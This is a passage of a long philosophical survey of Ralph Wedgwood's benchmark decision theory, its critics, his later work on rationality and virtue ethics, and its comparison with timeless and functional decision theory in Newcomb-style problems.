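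In a forum discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one reader wondered whether the problem would disappear if voters could express how strongly they prefer an option, as the impossibility in Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem does. It would not, because the ratings in the example are amounts of money, which already show strength of preference.

Wedgwood replied to an unpublished version of the argument. He sees no reason to accept the first condition, because on his approach all that matters is "how strongly and favourably" each option votes for itself. He compares rational choice to a debate in which the winners are those who argue best for themselves, not to an election.

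The reply suits BT's formula, which scores each option only from the standpoint of having chosen it, but not the exclusion rule. In the example, whichever of A and B gets the dollar weakly dominates the other solely because of what happens if the predictor predicted C. Wedgwood therefore has to consider that case to exclude the right box.

### The independence of irrelevant alternatives

According to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a further option never changes how two existing options rank against each other. Wedgwood accepts that BT violates this principle, and gives an example with three boxes and two states:

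| | Contents in state 1 | Contents in state 2 | Probability of state 2 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 0.9 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.9 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.1 |

When only two of the boxes are available, A beats B by +305 to −305, B beats C by −710 to −810, and C beats A by +45 to −405. Any ranking of all three must reverse at least one of these results.

The arithmetic is right, but the example conflicts with Wedgwood's own rule, which excludes weakly dominated options. Box C is as good as Box A in state 1 and better in state 2, so the agent should exclude A. Between B and C, the theory recommends B. The violation remains, since adding C to a choice between A and B changes the recommendation from A to B.

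If the agent does not exclude A, the benchmarks are about 667 and 900. A then scores highest with −67, followed by C with −510 and B with −677. Excluding A therefore moves B from last place to first. If Box A contains one dollar in state 1, however, Box C no longer dominates it, and A ranks first by more than 440. Adding a 10% chance of a dollar thus changes A from an option not worth considering to the best one by a wide margin. Podgorski objects that the exclusion rule produces such jumps.

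Wedgwood defends the violation with an argument that does not depend on the example. He says that nobody can be in a two-box situation and a three-box situation at once, and that an agent needs a ranking only for the situation she is in. The benchmarks are fixed within a situation, so she will rank A and B the same way whether she considers only those two or all three.

He has some support from Podgorski's theorem about theories that give each option a single score based on the voters' ratings. Suppose such a theory respects independence, and the A voter and the C voter both rate A and C at p. Then A and C must tie, so B compares with A exactly as it compares with C. That holds however the A and C voters rate B, and however the B voter rates A and C, so none of those ratings can matter. Only each voter's rating of her own option can matter, and that rating is the option's expected utility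 under EDT, so any theory of this type that departs from EDT must violate independence somewhere. CDT is not of this type, because it uses the agent's actual credences, but *Escaping the Cycle*, by Gallow, presents a decision in which orthodox CDT also appears to violate independence.

Schwarz agrees that new options can sometimes make a difference, but objects that under BT they do so in particular cases where they clearly should not. R. Bassett, in *A Critique of Benchmark Theory* (2015), argues that BT is committed to both endorsing and rejecting the principle. There is a tension in the draft, which first treats it as a defect that dreadful options could affect the choice and later dismisses the general principle. Wedgwood answers in a note that "sane" options may make a difference and "insane" ones may not, so his answer depends on the rule that separates them.

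Bassett thinks that Wedgwood's rule excluding weakly dominated options lacks motivation and threatens to conflict with traditional game theory, though a rule excluding strictly dominated options would be easier to justify. In a simple game that illustrates the conflict, two players each choose Up or Down, and each receives a dollar if both choose Up and nothing otherwise. Up weakly dominates Down, so Wedgwood's rule excludes Down from consideration. But if each player expects the other to choose Down, neither gains by switching, so game theorists count Down for both as an equilibrium.

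Bassett also offers a counterexample to BT, and Podgorski describes a two-option case with the same structure as one of Bassett's. If a predictor expected you to take box A, it put $10,000 in A and nothing in B. If it expected you to take B, it put $1,000 in B, left A empty and paid $1,000,000 into your bank account yesterday. BT recommends A, because A beats B by $10,000 if the predictor expected A, while B beats A by only $1,000 if it expected B. EDT recommends B. Bassett judges both choices rational, since each is the better one if you make it. Podgorski replies that neither EDT nor CDT yields that judgment either, and that a theorist who shares it could permit both options whenever both are ratifiable.

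### Pairwise comparison without a benchmark

Several later theories keep BT's rule for two options but drop the common benchmark. David Barnett accepts the pairwise preferences even when they form a cycle, as they do with Wedgwood's three boxes. Gallow considers cyclic preferences irrational, so he adds a step that turns the pairwise results into a choice, as does Podgorski.

Podgorski treats a decision as a round-robin tournament, in which each option faces every other under the two-option rule. Social choice theorists have devised many ways of picking winners from such results. Podgorski illustrates the approach with the "top cycle", the smallest set of options that all defeat every option outside it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing beats one-boxing and every dreadful option, so it wins no matter how many dreadful options there are. With the top cycle, adding an impermissible option never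 changes which others are permissible.

The drawback is that a dominated option can be permissible as part of a cycle. In Schwarz's first case, green beats red, red beats neither and neither beats green. The tournament therefore permits all three, including the green button, which is certain to pay less than $60. This is a modest improvement on BT without exclusions, which requires choosing green.

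Gallow instead accepts the pairwise preferences one at a time, from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In Schwarz's first case this gives the ranking red, neither, green, so the agent still passes up a sure $60 for an expected $5. In the second case it selects red, as Schwarz wanted.

Gallow's theory occasionally recommends a dominated option, and he defends this with a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. You point at a black box or a white box and get what is inside. A predictor put $100 in the box it expected you not to choose. Its prediction is always correct if you point with your left hand, but correct only half the time if you point with your right. Pointing with your right hand also costs a tiny fee, so pointing at either box with your left hand dominates pointing at the same box with your right. But you should expect nothing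 if you use your left hand, and nearly $50 if you use your right. Gallow's theory favours the right hand. Wedgwood's exclusion rule removes both right-handed options, leaving only the two from which you should expect nothing.

These theories agree about every pair of Wedgwood's three boxes but give different recommendations when all three are available. In BT's scores, A beats B by 610, C beats A by 450 and B beats C by 100. Gallow's method drops the weakest of these preferences and recommends C. Podgorski's tournament permits any of the three. BT recommends A if it averages over all the options, and B if it first excludes dominated ones.

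## Wedgwood's later account of rational choice, and benchmark theory in AI safety debates

All of these methods need numbers for how good each option is in each state, not just a ranking. BT weighs a gain of 10 in one state against a loss of 90 in another, which makes sense only if differences in value are comparable across states. Wedgwood's draft did not say whether the numbers measure preference or goodness, but in later work he argues that they measure goodness.

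### Rational choices and correct choices

In *The Value of Rationality* (2017), the first volume of a planned trilogy, Wedgwood separates whether an attitude is rational from whether it is correct. Rationality depends only on what is in the thinker's mind, whereas correctness depends on the world. A belief is correct if it is true. According to a passage that Kiesewetter (2019) quotes in *Review of The Value of Rationality by Ralph Wedgwood*, whether a choice is correct depends on whether the agent can carry it out and how good it would be to do so. If Paul is not a psychopath, pressing Egan's button would be the correct choice, since he would survive and get the world he wants, but it could still be irrational.

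Wedgwood connects rationality to correctness by saying that a rational thinker does as well as possible at minimising expected incorrectness, where the probabilities come from the thinker's own mental states. In a review of *The Value of Rationality*, Hasan explains this as meaning that if a way of thinking is rational, that is good news about how correct it is. When people ask why anyone should care about coherent attitudes if coherence is only a "pretty pattern" in the mind, Wedgwood answers that coherence is the best way to pursue correctness from the inside.

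The critical study *How many normative notions of rationality?* objects that some thinkers could be in circumstances where more coherent attitudes are less likely to be correct. Wedgwood can reply that the expectation of correctness is relative to the thinker's own mental states, which don't indicate that the circumstances are bad. But then the link between rationality and correctness is weaker than it first seems, because a rational thinker only has grounds to expect correctness and may reliably fail to achieve it.

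Kiesewetter raises a different objection, which concerns akrasia, or intending to do one thing while believing that another would be better. The book explains what is wrong with akrasia when agents are rationally certain that the other option is better, but most akratic people are not certain. Some of the remaining cases may not be irrational. Suppose you are 55% confident that A is better than B by 1, and 45% confident that B is better than A by 100. You believe that A is probably better, but B's expected value is higher by 44.45, so choosing B seems sensible. The book's explanation still does not cover an agent who is 95% sure that she is making a serious mistake and has no such gamble to justify her choice. An account in terms of expected incorrectness can criticise her too, but for the expected loss and not for the clash between her belief and her intention.

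The slogan about incorrectness also fits awkwardly with BT. A natural measure of an option's incorrectness is how far it falls short of the best option in the actual state. Minimising expected incorrectness would then be the same as minimising expected regret, a rule that Wedgwood rejected in the draft. In his counterexample to that rule, either choice is certain to be correct, but one beats its rival by 1 and the other by 100. The slogan gives no reason to prefer the second. Measuring incorrectness from the average option would restore BT, but options better than average would then have negative incorrectness, which is hard to make sense of.

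### Why preferences are not enough

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* (2017), Wedgwood argues against basing rational choice on preferences, as the "neo-Humean" view does. On that view, a rational choice maximises expected utility, and utility measures how strongly the agent prefers things. Its defenders rely on representation theorems, which prove that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. One axiom is transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Another is independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

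The theorems also require a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects. Wedgwood doubts that rationality can require this, because each preference uses some of the mind's finite capacity. Joyce and others reply that rational preferences need only be extendable to a complete ranking. Wedgwood accepts this for the sake of argument and turns to the coherence axioms. He asks what a preference is and considers three answers.

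- A preference might be a liking. But you can like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, without being irrational. Likings of this kind do not add up to a single consistent ranking.
- A preference might be a choice, or more exactly a commitment to treat A as eligible rather than B if you treat either as eligible. This fails in a case that Wedgwood adapts from John Broome, described below.
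- A preference might be a judgment that A is better than B. Such judgments satisfy the axioms if they follow the agent's expectations of goodness, but then goodness guides the choice and utility has no work left to do.

In Broome's case, you are choosing between a career in the army and a career in the church. Neither seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal, because adding $500 to the army salary would not make the army the better choice. With only these two options, both are eligible. If you are also offered the same army career with the extra $500, the better-paid army post and the church are both eligible, but the original army post is not, since you could have the same career for more money. So you now prefer the church to the original army post, which you did not before. A utility function cannot represent this change, because it gives each option a value that does not depend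 on what else is available.

A Humean could say that the army post with a better-paid rival is a different prospect from the army post without one. Wedgwood answers that the representation theorems need the same outcomes to appear in many different gambles, so the proof the Humean is trying to save would no longer work. It may be better for the Humean to argue that there is a fourth kind of attitude, an all-things-considered desire that results from reasoning but is not a belief about what is good. Wedgwood thinks any such state would be either a choice or a value judgment, but he shows only that existing descriptions of it are vague, not that it does not exist.

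Wedgwood himself proposes that rational choices maximise expected goodness of a special kind, which he calls choiceworthiness. The kind has to be special because people can rationally be cautious about ordinary goods. For example, they may take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, which averages 100.5. Choiceworthiness is defined as the kind of value for which such caution makes no sense, and Wedgwood acknowledges that it must be "tailor-made" for the theory. This risks leaving the theory with little content, because nobody can use it to guide a choice unless they can tell how choiceworthy an option is without first deciding whether choosing it is rational.

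### What happened to benchmark theory

In the 2017 paper, Wedgwood sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT. In a note, he gives both ways of assigning probabilities and says that the difference does not matter for his argument, which applies to any theory based on utility. However, after concluding from the career example that an option's choiceworthiness is relative to the choice situation, he adds in a later note that this point can help to give "a new and better solution to the Newcomb paradox". He cites his paper on Gandalf there, so he still stood by BT in 2017.

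The two ideas are compatible, because BT's benchmarks also depend on which options are available, and BT does not require the values to be preferences. But BT does not explain the career example. The example involves no uncertainty, so it has only one state of nature, and BT subtracts the same benchmark from every option. Adding a better-paid army post therefore cannot change how the original post compares with the church. BT can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives only when there are at least two states. The example is also a problem for BT, because BT has to average the values of the options and cannot do so if an army career and a church career have no common scale.

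Wedgwood returned to decision theory in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* (2023), a conference draft of a chapter published in 2025. He wants an ethical theory that handles uncertainty without judging acts only by their consequences. Acts can be more or less just, beneficent or prudent, and how just an act is may depend on facts the agent does not know. For each virtue he measures how far an act falls short of the best available act, and calls the shortfall a degree of vice. An act's expected overall vice is

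OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ × Vᵢ(A, w) × P(w | A)

where Vᵢ(A, w) is the act's degree of vice i in possible world w, and αᵢ is the weight of that vice. The agent has most reason to do the act with the lowest total.

In one example, taken from Seth Lazar, Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill and using his body as a shield. She is 90% sure that Bill ordered the attack. Killing him has an injustice of 10 if he did not order it and none if he did, so its expected vice is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If she lets herself die, her imprudence is 10. With these weights she has most reason to kill Bill, though Wedgwood allows that a saintly person could reasonably give prudence less weight and let herself die.

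The formula uses the probability of each world given the act, as both EDT and BT do, but the draft never mentions BT or Newcomb's problem. Egan, whose cases had prompted BT, raises the issue in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, "Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics"* (2023), where he asks whether the dispute between EDT and CDT arises again within the new theory. A background fact can affect how virtuous an act is, and the act can be evidence about that fact. An agent might then avoid an act only because it would be bad news about her circumstances, which is the complaint causal theorists have always made about EDT.

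Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what "falls short of the best" means. Suppose prudence is the only virtue relevant to Newcomb's problem, imprudence is measured in dollars, and the predictor is almost certain to be right.

| | Shortfall from the best outcome in any state | Shortfall from the best outcome in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |

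The theory agrees with EDT and recommends one box if it uses a single baseline for all states. Giving each state its own baseline makes it recommend both boxes, but also turns it back into the regret rule. Wedgwood's examples do not make clear which he intends. In one, a man can choose whether to throw a dart. If he hits the bullseye, 10,000 people get a small reward, and if he misses, a demon kills an innocent person. Wedgwood counts a miss partly as a failure to help the 10,000, which suggests a single baseline. But he also assumes that there is no fact beforehand about where the dart would land, so the example has no state of nature within which to compare the two acts.

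None of this amounts to a retraction of BT. USC Dornsife's *Published Articles* lists no title about Newcomb's problem after 2013, and none of the seven unfinished papers on its *Online Papers* page (2023), revised in April 2026, has such a title. Titles are weak evidence, since the 2017 paper's title does not mention the problem either. The second volume of the trilogy, *Rationality and Belief* (2023), applies the general account to belief. A full statement of BT would fit most naturally in the third, which Wedgwood planned to call *The Rationality of Choice*. No title on either list concerns artificial intelligence.

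### Agents that win

BT reached readers interested in AI through the March 2013 version of the *Decision Theory FAQ*. Decision theory has practical relevance for these readers because anyone with a copy of a program can run it to find out what the program will do, which makes a reliable predictor less far-fetched for software than for a person. The FAQ describes BT as telling agents to give their future selves good news about how well off they are compared with how well off they could have been. It finds "strong reasons" in BT's favour, because BT recommends both chewing the gum that protects against abscesses and not pressing the Psychopath Button. The reasons it gives against BT are Briggs's objections and, for anyone who favours one-boxing, BT's advice to take both boxes.

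That last objection rests on a standard that the guide takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who holds that a rational agent should "win". An agent who maximises expected utility should end up with a lot of utility, and respectable-looking reasoning doesn't excuse her if she doesn't. This standard turns the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument into a test for decision theories, and a theory must do more than recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem to pass it. The guide gives two cases in which both EDT and CDT fail.

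In Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert promises a reward to a driver who can tell whether he is lying. The man knows he will not pay, because once he is safely home, paying would only cost him money. The driver can therefore tell that he is lying and leaves him in the desert. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1 million in the second only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind if you saw the million. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see, so they almost always find the second box empty.

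The guide does not apply BT to these cases, but BT's verdicts are easy to work out. The agent already knows the state of nature when she chooses, and BT picks the best option in a known state. Under BT, the hitchhiker should not pay and the player should take both boxes. By Yudkowsky's standard, BT therefore loses wherever EDT and CDT both lose because the agent already knows the state. It also loses in the original Newcomb's problem, where EDT wins.

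Causal theorists answer that the standard confuses the best decision with the best type of agent. Suppose an engineer is writing a program that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will read the code before filling the box. A one-boxing program will earn $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program $1,000. The engineer's work causes the prediction, so writing the one-boxing program is the rational choice under CDT, EDT and BT. The causal theorist can agree and still say that the program, once it is running and the box is full, passes up a free $1,000. A disposition to make a bad decision can be profitable, just as irrationality could be if an eccentric billionaire rewarded it. Hasan reports that Wedgwood discusses rewards of that sort in the book and argues that they give the wrong kind of reason, since they can make an attitude profitable without making it rational.

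For someone designing an AI system, this answer makes the dispute matter much less, because she should build the same machine under all three theories. But if the predictor filled the box before she started, based on a prediction of what she would write, then she faces Newcomb's problem herself. CDT and BT now imply that she should write the program that takes both boxes, while EDT still implies that she should write the one that takes only one box.

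Under Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose as if she were settling the result of the abstract computation that produces her decision. An accurate predictor has in effect run the same computation, so a TDT agent takes one box. Nothing else runs that computation in the chewing-gum case, so she should chew, as she should under CDT. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed the idea into functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where the procedure runs.

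TDT does not always meet the winning standard either. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 because it landed tails. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Being such a person is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but paying gains you nothing once the coin has landed tails. According to the *Decision Theory FAQ*, TDT recommends refusing, as do CDT and EDT. BT also recommends refusing.

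The disagreement between TDT and BT over Newcomb's problem is more about which facts to treat as given than about Gandalf's advice. Wedgwood treats the contents of the box as a state of nature. A follower of TDT thinks that her computation determines both the contents and her choice, and that only the predictor's reliability is outside her control. Suppose she kept BT's formula but used "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states. One-boxing is $999,000 better than two-boxing in the first state and $1,001,000 worse in the second. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, BT would then recommend one-boxing whenever its accuracy is above 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold.

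A causal theorist will object that these are not states of nature, because once the contents of the box are fixed, whether the prediction is right depends on what the agent does. Similarly, whether Harry wins his bet on the baseball game depends partly on which bet he takes. The defender of TDT has to explain why a computation's influence on an earlier prediction counts as control when ordinary causes do not affect earlier events. BT cannot settle this question, because its formula applies only once we have specified which facts the agent can affect.
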